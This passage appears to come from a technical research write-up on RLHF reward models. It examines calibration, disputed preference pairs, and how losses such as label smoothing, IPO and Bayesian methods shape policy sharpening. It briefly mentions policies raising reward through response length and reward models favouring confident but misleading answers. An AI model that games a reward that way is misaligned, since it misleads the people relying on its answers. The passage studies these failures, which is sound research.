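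Both sets of results come from verifiable rewards, which score all valid answers equally. The feedback mechanism also applies to learned rewards, since its equation holds for any scores. But learned scores rarely tie, so the optimum already favours some acceptable responses over others. If a policy trained on preferences is narrow, the cause could therefore be the reward margins, the training path or both. Training from several starting points with the same reward model and β would help separate these causes, because this changes the path but not the optimum.

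## Are trained reward models overconfident?

Blaming the reward model's loss assumes that trained reward models imply more lopsided preferences than people show. Calibration tests can check this, but only part of the test is possible with most datasets.

### How to measure calibration

Suppose we collect all the test pairs for which a reward model implies a probability of about 80% that annotators prefer the higher-scored response. If the model is well calibrated, annotators chose that response in about 80% of these pairs. A rate of 65% would mean the margins are overconfident, and 90% would mean they are too small. Repeating this for other ranges of implied probability gives a calibration curve.

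The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two rates:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |observed rate in b − implied rate in b|,

where n_b is the number of pairs in group b and n is the total. If half the pairs have an implied rate of 90% and an observed rate of 80%, and the other half have no gap, the ECE is 0.05.

Preference datasets usually list the winning response first. If we keep that order, the first response wins 100% of the time in every group, and a model that correctly implies 60% looks wrong by 40 points. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that only probabilities of 0 or 1 could then give zero error. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, therefore counts every pair in both orders. On the resulting plot, an overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident model's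 curve is S-shaped.

ECE is a poor guide to sharpening. It uses absolute gaps, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A useless model that implies 50% for every pair gets a perfect score. ECE also measures gaps in probability, while the optimal policy depends on reward margins. Implying 99.9% where 99% is correct adds less than 0.01 to the error, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the other by about 11 billion.

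### Right on average, wrong on every pair

With one label per pair, a calibration test can only show whether the margins are right on average. Suppose a reward model implies 80% for 1,000 pairs. On half of them people split 60 to 40, and on the other half everyone prefers the same response. About 300 labels from the first half and all 500 from the second will agree with the model. That is 800 of 1,000, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though every margin is wrong. For the 60 to 40 pairs, given equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policy favors the preferred response by about a million to one, when the correct margin would give 58 to one. More pairs with one label each would not reveal the problem.

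Several labels on the same pair could reveal errors that the ECE misses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares the model's probability with the share of annotators who chose each response, and averages the squared differences (the Brier score). In the example, the squared difference is 0.04 for every pair, even though the ECE is zero.

However, the share is only an estimate. With four annotators, chance adds an average of 0.06 to the score of a 60 to 40 pair, which is more than the error we are trying to detect. With 25 annotators, as in Jiang and colleagues' data, it adds about 0.01.

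Few datasets come close to that number. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) found that most existing ones have too few annotators per pair for reliable estimates, so it used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce ten labels for each of 1,000 test prompts. These labels are cheap, but they measure how much one language model's judgments vary, which may be quite different from how much people disagree.

### Early plots and recent benchmarks

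Bai and colleagues' 2022 calibration plots are still some of the best evidence against general overconfidence. For each score difference, the plots compare how often annotators chose the higher-scoring response with the rate predicted by the logistic curve. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

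Bai and colleagues trained these models with the ordinary logistic loss and one label per pair. They typically made a single pass through the data, so the result fits the argument that underfitting keeps margins finite. The result also shows that single labels do not always inflate margins on new pairs.

The test has gaps where sharpening matters most. The data excluded the mildest preferences, so many of the closest pairs were missing. The labels came from a particular group of crowdworkers, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Margins that are accurate for one group can be overconfident for another. Bai and colleagues also limit their conclusion to responses like those in the training data, and they report serious failures once policy training pushed scores much higher.

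Later studies mostly test reward models on benchmarks. *RewardUQ* trained models on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and tested them on RewardBench. The calibration plots cover models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 for every method. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when they clearly favoured one response. *RewardUQ* suggests that larger models improved less on its ranking score because they were more overconfident.

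This is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because *RewardUQ* chose its training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data. An ECE of 0.1 can also be harmful. If a reward model gives a 70% preference probability to a response that 60% of people prefer, the optimal policy's odds for that response at β = 0.1 are about 4,800 to one instead of 58 to one.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that adding noise to the training labels of a Llama 2-based reward model trained on UltraFeedback lowered its calibration error on RewardBench. Noisy labels usually lead to smaller margins, so this is a further hint that the original margins were too large for that benchmark.

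*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covers the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Most prompts in this benchmark have four candidate responses, one of them correct. The paper converts the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which each response's chance of being ranked first is its share of the total strength. It then sorts the probabilities into ten groups and computes the ECE.

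The paper charts the errors of the ten best-calibrated models, which include Skywork models and others built on Llama. It doesn't report whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence predicts correctness less well in mathematics because small mistakes can ruin an answer.

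The paper may also be miscalculating the probabilities. Its formula divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards, but Bradley-Terry scores are logarithms of strengths and need exponentiating first. For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the correct probability for the top response is 64%, while dividing the raw scores gives 50%. Adding 5 to every score should leave the probabilities unchanged, but dividing the raw scores would then give 31%. The paper may be using the same symbol for scores it has already exponentiated. If not, the errors it reports do not measure the calibration of Bradley-Terry margins.

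Even with the right formula, tests on these benchmarks compare a model's confidence with its accuracy at picking a designated correct answer, rather than with people's preferences. If everyone prefers the correct answer, a very large margin is accurate. Thies and colleagues also had to exclude the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which a prompt has several correct answers. Those prompts are the most like our example of two acceptable bear stories.

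### Winning comparisons and being likely

A reward model that predicts choices well can still give misleading probabilities for other things. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a language model that predicts what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube. The push has 12 possible outcomes, and their true probabilities are known because a simulation runs through 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. For each comparison, the simulation draws a real outcome, and a judge picks whichever of two candidates is closer to it.

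As a simpler case, suppose a cube lands on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. When it lands on the left, "middle" loses to "left" but beats "right". When it lands on the right, the reverse happens. Each outcome therefore wins half its comparisons against each of the others, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three a probability of one third, even though the cube never lands in the middle.

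Shi and colleagues started with an accurate model and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on 64 comparisons per situation. The probability it gave to outcomes that never occurred in the simulation rose from 0.8% to 39% in one run and 43% in another. More comparisons didn't help, because the loss was lowest near the model this training produced. A different loss, which accounted for the judge's rule, kept this probability below 1% with the same comparisons.

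The distribution became flatter, with its effective number of outcomes rising from 1.7 to about 4.2, while its most likely outcome was still correct about as often as before. So this is not an example of overconfident margins, and it comes from one small model, one simulated task and one judge. The narrower lesson for reward models is that a margin of 1.4 can correctly predict that 80% of people will choose a response without implying an 80% chance that the response is true.

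### Confidence in the wording

Researchers also use "overconfidence" to describe answers that express too much confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give such answers higher scores. They added a random confidence rating, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each of a set of responses from RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in this rating, ArmoRM scored the more confident copy higher for 97% of the good responses and 87% of the bad ones.

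The ratings could reverse ArmoRM's preference between two responses. It originally preferred the worse response in about 8% of pairs, but this rose to 59% when the worse response had a high rating and the better one had a low rating. For a model trained with DPO, the same change raised the share from 25% to 36%.

These counts show which copy scored higher, but not by how much. A reward model could favour confident wording by a tiny margin every time, or have hugely inflated margins without favouring confident wording. The papers also use ECE to measure different things. Leng and colleagues use it to compare a language model's stated confidence with the accuracy of its answers, not a reward margin with people's choices.

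The two problems can occur together. In a test of honesty and helpfulness, Bai and colleagues found three comparisons where their reward model strongly preferred the wrong response. In each case, it favoured a polished but misleading answer over an admission of ignorance.

### Agreed and disputed pairs

The most direct evidence on disagreement comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses two datasets with several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. They could prefer either response, slightly or significantly, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* treats a one-point difference in score as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

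A pair counts as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. In a sample of disputed pairs, the most common cause was the length or detail of the responses, which contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so most of these disputes seem to reflect taste or different readings of the prompt.

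Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that each model implied for the response it scored higher, so these probabilities cannot be below 50%. The last row shows how often the models' choices matched individual annotators' labels.

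| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Disputed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly disputed | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Match with annotators' labels | 66.3% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |

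In an agreed preference, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. In an agreed tie, most annotators called a tie. In a strongly disputed pair, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The models barely distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, training on all labels lowered the probabilities but left the two groups almost equal, at 66.3% and 66.9%. On HelpSteer2, the disputed pairs' margins were three or four percentage points smaller. In every case, strongly disputed pairs had larger margins than disputed pairs as a whole.

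This might partly reflect how the paper sorted the pairs. If people prefer a response 80 to 20, four annotators will disagree 59% of the time. So some agreed and disputed pairs differ only by chance, and even a perfect reward model would give them the same margin. That cannot be the whole explanation, because other models could partly predict the disputes from the text. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of judgments for each response, then tested how well they could pick out strongly disputed pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Using small Bradley-Terry margins to pick out these pairs scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

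The logistic loss is not the only cause of overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' scores by minimizing squared error, which has a finite best fit even when every label agrees. With majority labels, the average score gap was still slightly larger on strongly disputed pairs (0.83) than on agreed preferences (0.81), and training on all labels gave the same pattern.

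### Whether the errors are general

The last two rows of the table give a rough test of average calibration. With majority labels, the models' average implied probability was higher than their agreement with annotators by ten points on MultiPref and four on HelpSteer2. With all labels, the gap was almost zero on MultiPref and one point on HelpSteer2. The comparison is rough because it depends on how the paper counted ties, and because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an average.

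Majority voting explains this pattern well. If people prefer one kind of response 80 to 20, a majority of three annotators favours it 90% of the time. A model that fits the majority labels correctly will therefore overstate how often individual people prefer that kind of response. Using one random annotator's label per pair avoids this bias, since 20% of the labels across many similar pairs still go to the minority's choice. This may be why Bai and colleagues' models were well calibrated with single labels.

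The evidence points to errors concentrated on disputed and nearly tied pairs, and doesn't support the claim that reward models are overconfident in general. Accurate or overly small margins on other pairs can offset these errors in the average. If the loss were to blame, we would also expect the largest margins on agreed pairs, but the average probability there was at most 79%, a margin of about 1.3. These models evidently stopped far short of the unlimited margins needed to fit unanimous labels perfectly.

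Small errors on ties are hard to avoid. Even with all labels, the MultiPref model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 58% when most annotators saw no difference. Random noise in the margins with a standard deviation of about 0.4 could produce this figure. But at β = 0.1, a 58% preference becomes odds of 25 to one in the optimal policy, so a reward model can look well calibrated and still cause severe sharpening between equally good responses.

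Neither dataset can show how large the error is on a particular pair. Four annotators would split three to one in favour of the more popular response 35% of the time if 60% of people preferred it, and 41% of the time if 80% did, so a three-to-one split hardly distinguishes the two cases. The test sets are also small, with only 74 strongly disputed pairs from MultiPref and 69 from HelpSteer2. A better test would collect dozens of human judgments on each of many pairs, using responses sampled from the policy during training.

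## Does softening or bounding the reward model's loss help?

When every label on a pair agrees, no finite margin minimizes the logistic loss. Several methods change the loss so that a finite margin does. That margin can still be far too large for the policy objective, and most of these methods also shrink margins that were already accurate.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the training target for the preferred response from 1 to 1 − ε and raises the target for the other response from 0 to ε. For a single label in favour of story A, the loss at margin Δ becomes

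−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

With smoothing ε, the slope of the label-smoothed loss with respect to the margin Δ is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε). This is zero when the implied preference σ(Δ) equals 1 − ε, so the margin that minimizes the loss is log((1 − ε)/ε).

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) rewrites this loss as the ordinary logistic loss plus εΔ. The logistic loss pushes the margin up less as the margin grows, while εΔ pushes it down with constant strength ε. The margin stops growing where the two balance, which is where the total loss is lowest.

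With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2. This caps the margin when the model can fit each pair separately, but the cap is loose. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy can still favour one response by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

Smoothing also shrinks margins that were already correct. If a share p of the labels favours A, the average target becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With ε = 0.1, a true 60 to 40 preference becomes 58 to 42, and the margin falls from 0.41 to 0.32. The table shows both effects, with odds computed for β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities.

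| ε | Margin, unanimous labels | Odds, unanimous labels | Margin, 60 to 40 | Odds, 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9 × 10¹⁹ to 1 | 0.40 | 53 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 0.32 | 25 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 million to 1 | 0.24 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 0.08 | 2.2 to 1 |

For mild preferences, smoothing multiplies the margin by roughly 1 − 2ε, so setting ε to 0.1 has about the same effect on them as raising β from 0.1 to 0.125.

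If the reward model is accurate, raising β is a better way to keep both bear stories than smoothing the labels. With β at 0.1 and ε at 0.4, the policy favours the gentle story over the comic one by 2.2 to 1, and over the story without the seal (a 90 to 10 preference) by 25 to 1. Without smoothing, a β of 0.5 gives nearly the same odds between the two good stories but favours the gentle story over the one without the seal by 81 to 1. Smoothing compresses large margins more than small ones, so it preserves the probability of bad responses as well as good ones. However, smoothing makes the margin finite when labels are unanimous, which no value of β can do.

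Smoothing gives a disputed pair the same target as an agreed one when each has a single label. If the network fits the labels individually, both pairs get a margin of 2.2.

Conservative DPO applies the same smoothing to DPO's implicit margin, so the same limits apply to how far training shifts the policy's odds.

Robust DPO has a similar-sounding name but moves the margins the other way. It assumes that a known fraction ε of the labels are mistakes and reweights the loss to undo them on average. If ℓ(Δ) is the ordinary logistic loss, the new loss is

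[(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) − ε ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

When 60% of the labels favour A and ε is 0.1, the best fit implies a preference of 62.5%, and the margin grows from 0.41 to 0.51. When all the labels agree, there is again no finite best margin, and the gradient that raises the margin does not approach zero. Enlarging the margin is reasonable if the minority labels are errors, but it makes sharpening worse if they reflect taste.

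### Smoothing in trained reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tested smoothing on different kinds of preference data. They trained ten reward models, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the ten margins between the chosen and rejected responses and used the average as a measure of preference strength.

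The average margin was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the models tended to score the response the annotator had rejected higher. At the other extreme, the average margin was 9.2 for a pair that contrasted a refusal to reveal a singer's home address with an offer to provide it. Reward models can therefore produce margins well above 2.2 on some pairs, even though the average margins in *Diverging Preferences* were much smaller.

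The researchers then divided the data into tenths by preference strength and trained new models on each tenth. On the strongest tenth, the ordinary training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Smoothing prevented this and improved accuracy considerably. Smoothing had almost no effect on pairs whose responses barely differed.

Those ambiguous pairs are most like our two bear stories, but accuracy doesn't show whether their margins shrank. The experiment is evidence that smoothing helps prevent overfitting, but not that it makes the margins more accurate.

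Wang and colleagues also trained policies against several of their reward models. The KL divergence rose sharply and erratically late in training with ordinary reward models, but steadily with those trained on corrected or smoothed labels. The smoothed version also used an adaptive margin and smoothed only the pairs with negative preference strength, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

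These policies had no KL penalty to preserve variety. GPT-4 judged their responses clearly more harmless than those of a policy trained on ordinary rewards, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. The study measured accuracy, win rates, KL divergence and perplexity, but not how varied the responses were.

*GRAM* tests smoothing in a different kind of reward model, a language model that reads two responses together and predicts a token naming the better one. The table shows the effect of setting ε to 0.1. The second benchmark covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

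| Model size and benchmark | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, RewardBench | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| 8 billion, HHH-Alignment | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| 3 billion, RewardBench | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| 3 billion, HHH-Alignment | 77.2% | 78.1% |

These differences are small, and one is negative. The full method reached 85.1% on RewardBench with the larger model, but it also included a stage of training on responses without preference labels. GRAM's main results are accuracies and the reward scores of responses chosen from a larger sample, so they don't measure variety either.

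Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling*, smooth much more lightly, counting a unanimous rating as 99.9% instead of 100%. In a Bradley-Terry model, this would still allow a margin of 6.9. Their model instead predicts what share of people would place a response in each of six categories, such as "helpful and harmless", and averages fixed category scores, which range from −3 to 1, weighted by those shares.

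The ratings may preserve more variety than the smoothing does. Suppose 60% of people rate the gentle story as helpful and harmless (a score of 1), 40% say the same of the comic story, and everyone else rates the story neutral but harmless (0.5). The average scores are then 0.8 and 0.7, and at β = 0.1 this gap gives odds of only 2.7 to 1. The bounds on the scores matter less, since they permit a gap of 4, which would give odds of e^40 to 1. Li and colleagues used a commercial language model to simulate the crowd of raters, and they evaluated trained policies partly by their reward model's predicted ratings, which measure quality rather than variety.

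### Adaptive margins widen the gap

The adaptive margin in *Secrets of RLHF* is easy to confuse with a margin cap, but it has the opposite purpose. It makes the loss require a larger gap between the two scores:

−log σ(Δ − m),

where m is the preference strength estimated by the ten models. (The printed formula puts m outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training, so this is presumably a misprint.) At a margin of 2, the ordinary loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.12. If m is also 2, the push is still 0.5, as strong as it would normally be at a margin of zero.

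Subtracting the estimated margin in the loss can double margins that were already right. Suppose people split 60 to 40 and the ten models correctly estimate the margin at 0.41. For labels that favour the comic story, the estimated strength is −0.41. The average loss over all labels is lowest when Δ − 0.41 equals the log-odds of the labels, which is also 0.41. The new margin is therefore 0.81, which at β = 0.1 raises the policy's odds from 58 to 1 to about 3,300 to 1.

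Wang and colleagues found that adding an adaptive margin improved accuracy on the data as a whole, though only slightly on the strongest tenth. This helps if the goal is to rank responses. But when they trained a policy against a reward model with only this change, the KL divergence was as unstable late in training as with ordinary rewards.

### Labels that soften during training

Ordinary smoothing treats every label alike. Iterative data smoothing, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, can soften labels more when there is less evidence behind them. Training starts with the ordinary labels of 0 and 1, and each pass through the data has two steps. The first updates the reward model using the current labels. The second moves each label part of the way towards the model's new prediction:

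new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × predicted preference.

Here b is the label rate, which the paper calls β, though it is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Suppose one annotator chose the gentle story, so the label is 1, and after the first pass the model predicts 60%. With b at 0.7, the label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the prediction rises to 65% after the second pass, the label falls to 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.67, so the model is now training towards a mild preference instead of certainty.

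Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit by how fast a pair's margin changes relative to its labels. With many comparisons, the margin reaches roughly the right value before the labels have moved much, while with few, the labels soften before the margin can grow much.

The paper proves that if training continues until nothing changes, every response has the same reward, so the method depends on stopping in time. But the proof uses a single softened value for all the labels on a pair, while the algorithm as described softens each label separately, which gives a different result.

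Consider a pair whose responses appear nowhere else. The margin rises in proportion to the gap between the average label and the prediction, and the average label falls in proportion to the same gap. Each unit of margin gained therefore lowers the average label by a fixed amount. If steps are small, training ends when

Δ = k (p − σ(Δ)),

where p is the original share of labels favouring A and k is the speed of the margin relative to the speed of the labels. The value of k increases with the number of comparisons.

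| k | Final margin, unanimous labels | Final margin, 60 to 40 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.39 |

This is closer to what we want than a fixed cap. A unanimous pair has a small margin when it has few comparisons and a large one when it has many, and the margin for a pair split 60 to 40 approaches its correct value of 0.41 as comparisons accumulate. In a dataset with one label per pair, the method has to rely on the network treating similar pairs alike.

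Zhu and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the original labels and gives less weight to comparisons the model is unsure about. With unlimited data, the true margins are a stable solution for this version, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse and still overfitted.

Zhu and colleagues tested the main version of iterative data smoothing on bandits with 10 and 20 arms and only 60 comparisons. The ordinary model overfitted, as did a "pessimistic" model that deducts more from the scores of rarely compared arms. With iterative data smoothing, the loss on all possible comparisons kept falling until training converged. As the KL penalty weakened, the policy trained on the smoothed model's rewards reached the highest true reward, while the policies trained on the other two models got worse. They ran this test with only one random seed.

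The larger experiments trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the reward models from the overfitting test and scored it with the large reward model that had supplied the labels. The policy's score started to fall after a few thousand steps with the ordinary loss but kept rising with iterative data smoothing. Smoothing also produced a better policy in a second experiment on summaries, although the reward models differed little in accuracy there.

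These results are useful evidence about reward quality, but Zhu and colleagues measured loss, accuracy and reward, and did not measure how varied the policy's responses were. They also set the KL coefficient to 0.001, which is so low that the optimal policy would be extremely concentrated even with much softer rewards.

### Identity preference optimization

Azar and colleagues use the preference probability itself as the policy's reward, whereas the standard objective uses its log-odds. Raising the probability from 90% to 100% therefore adds no more reward than raising it from 50% to 60%. They call the method identity preference optimization (IPO) because it applies the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged, to the probability.

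A response's reward is the chance that people prefer it to a response drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. Suppose this distribution contains only stories A and B, in equal proportions, and a share p of people prefers A. Half the time A is compared with itself, which counts as a 50% preference, and half the time with B. Its reward is therefore 0.25 + p/2, and B's is 0.25 + (1 − p)/2. The margin is p − ½, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by

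exp((p − ½)/β).

The table compares the odds of A to B at β = 0.1, again with equal reference probabilities.

| People preferring A | Logistic loss | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion to 1 | 3.9 million to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 100% | unlimited | 3.5 billion to 1 | 148 to 1 |

Like DPO, IPO needs no separate reward model. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the winner over the loser. For each label, IPO minimizes the squared error

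(h − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. If six labels favour A and four favour B, the six pull A's log-odds towards 5 and the four pull them towards −5. The squared error is lowest at the average, 1, which gives the odds of 2.7 to 1 in the table.

A pair with a single label has no such average, so IPO's target odds are 148 to 1 even if people actually split 60 to 40. This is far better than having no limit, but still about 55 times the odds IPO would reach with accurate preference rates.

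Azar and colleagues tested IPO on the same three ranked responses that made DPO choose the top one every time. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference policy, IPO's formula gives the three responses probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, but 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1. Such a ranking can easily arise by chance, so IPO can still produce a very narrow policy from noise when β is small.

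These experiments measured each response's probability directly, so they do show how concentrated the policy was. But they used only three or four possible responses and no language model.

IPO's advantage for mild preferences is also partly a matter of scale. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) observes that the logistic loss needs a higher β than the squared loss to regularize the policy equally. Near an even split, the log-odds are about four times p − ½, so IPO at β = 0.025 is roughly comparable to the logistic loss at β = 0.1. At these settings, a 60 to 40 preference gives odds of 55 to 1 under IPO and 58 to 1 under the logistic loss. IPO is still milder for extreme preferences. At 90%, it gives about 9 million to 1, compared with 3.5 billion to 1 under the logistic loss. For unanimous preferences, IPO gives 485 million to 1, while the logistic loss has no limit.

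The squared loss also doesn't fully control the KL divergence. *Generalized Preference Optimization* gives an example where a squared penalty on the log-ratios has several minima, some far from the reference policy. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the penalty without bringing the policy closer to the reference.

### How the shape of the loss affects the policy

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) explains the difference between the two losses by their curvature, or how quickly each loss rises on either side of its minimum. If the loss is nearly flat there, a policy can have almost the lowest possible loss and still be far from the best policy.

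The logistic loss is nearly flat at large margins, while the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the KL divergence between the ideal and learned policies, and the bound gets worse as curvature decreases. For the logistic loss, the relevant curvature can shrink exponentially as the range of log-ratios grows.

The theorem assumes that the chosen loss can recover a suitable ideal policy and that the training data cover the responses this policy would produce. The ideal policy also differs between losses. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the squared loss corresponds to a model in which the preference probability changes linearly with the reward margin, and that this model is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

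They tested both losses by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the new summaries with those of the starting model. With the logistic loss, which is DPO, the summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then became much worse. With the squared loss, which is a version of IPO, they at first improved at a similar rate and then stayed good.

By the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. This means DPO changed the odds between the two responses in a typical pair by a factor of about 5 × 10³¹, and IPO by a factor of about 110. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DPO used a coefficient β of 0.1 and IPO used 0.5. The target gap in this version of IPO is 1/β, so lowering β to 0.1 would have raised the target from 2 to 10. However, 0.1 was the best of the three settings tried for DPO, and IPO's results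 varied little with β.

DPO also sharply reduced the probability of both the preferred and the rejected summaries, as in the failure that Fisch and colleagues describe. IPO reduced both much less. This is the best evidence here that a bounded target prevents extreme log-ratios in a real language model. However, Agarwal and colleagues measured quality by win rate and log-ratios only on pairs from the training data, and they did not measure how many different summaries the policy would write for the same post.

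### Penalties on extreme scores

Developers can also keep the logistic loss and add a penalty on the scores. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace overfitting to the network's last hidden state, which represents the response just before scoring. The score can grow when this state's norm (its length) increases, even if its direction stays the same. They found that Bradley-Terry training spreads these norms out too much, and they identify this as the main cause of poor performance on unfamiliar prompts and responses.

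Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, penalizes the reward model when the scores in a training batch do not add up to zero. The penalty is meant to discourage extreme scores, which reduces the spread of the norms.

The penalty does not directly limit the margins. If the gentle story scores 5 and the comic story −5, the sum is zero but the margin is 10. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so a model could satisfy the penalty by shifting that level without changing any margin. The penalty can therefore affect margins only indirectly, through the parameters that different responses share.

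Hong and colleagues' method did improve the rankings. At the 8-billion-parameter scale, they report a gain of more than 5% over the previous best reward models on complex preference tasks. A policy trained with their reward model wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The shorter responses suggest that the policy relied less on length, a common way to raise the reward without improving the answer. None of these results shows whether the policy still produced several different acceptable answers.

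### A Bayesian loss with a finite optimum

A Bayesian reward model can represent how weak the evidence from a single label is. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a network to predict a distribution over the preference probability. The network outputs a utility and a confidence score for each response. The distribution's mean is the usual logistic function of the difference in utilities, and the confidence scores determine how tightly the distribution clusters around that mean.

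The loss has two parts. One rewards the model for giving a high probability to the annotator's choice. The other is a KL penalty, with weight λ, for moving the model's distribution over preference rates away from a uniform prior, in which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This penalty applies to the reward model, not to the policy.

The paper's theorem gives (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ) as the best mean for a single label. This mean corresponds to odds of 1 + 1/λ, so the best margin is log(1 + 1/λ).

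| λ | Implied preference | Margin | Odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.69 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.1 | 59,000 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 2.4 | 26 billion to 1 |

When λ = 1, the margin is the one that a single label justifies if every preference rate was equally likely beforehand. Under that prior, once one person chooses A, Bayes' rule gives a two in three chance that the next person will also choose A.

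For one label, the result matches ordinary label smoothing with ε set to λ/(1 + 2λ), or one third when λ is 1. Like label smoothing, it shrinks the margins of well-measured preferences too much. If the labels on a pair split 60 to 40 and the loss is averaged over them, the best margin at λ = 1 is 0.13 instead of 0.41. Averaging gives ten labels the same total weight as one, so the prior has the same influence however many labels a pair has.

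The method weakens the prior differently, by giving the penalty a weight of λ/N, where N is the number of example comparisons the model reads before judging a new pair. With λ at 1 and 16 examples, the best margin rises to 2.8, which at β = 0.1 allows odds of about 2 trillion to 1. This makes sense if the examples show the preferences of the person whose choice the model is predicting. It makes less sense for two stories on which people with the same general preferences would still disagree.

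The theorem assumes the mean and confidence can take any value for each pair. A real network shares parameters between pairs, and its training may stop before reaching the optimum, so its margins can be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

More examples raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, from 60.5% to 70.8%. The researchers also tested calibration on pairs of answers to moral dilemmas, by reversing the preferences in a varying share of the examples and measuring how closely the model's choices followed that share. Its calibration error was lower than that of a language model acting as a judge. This test is more relevant to sharpening than accuracy alone, because it checks whether mixed evidence produces mixed preferences. The reinforcement learning results cover accuracy on mathematics problems, where the policy scored more than 2.5 percentage points higher than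 one trained with an exact answer checker, but they do not include a measure of how varied its solutions were.

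## Does rescaling or squashing the reward before policy training help?

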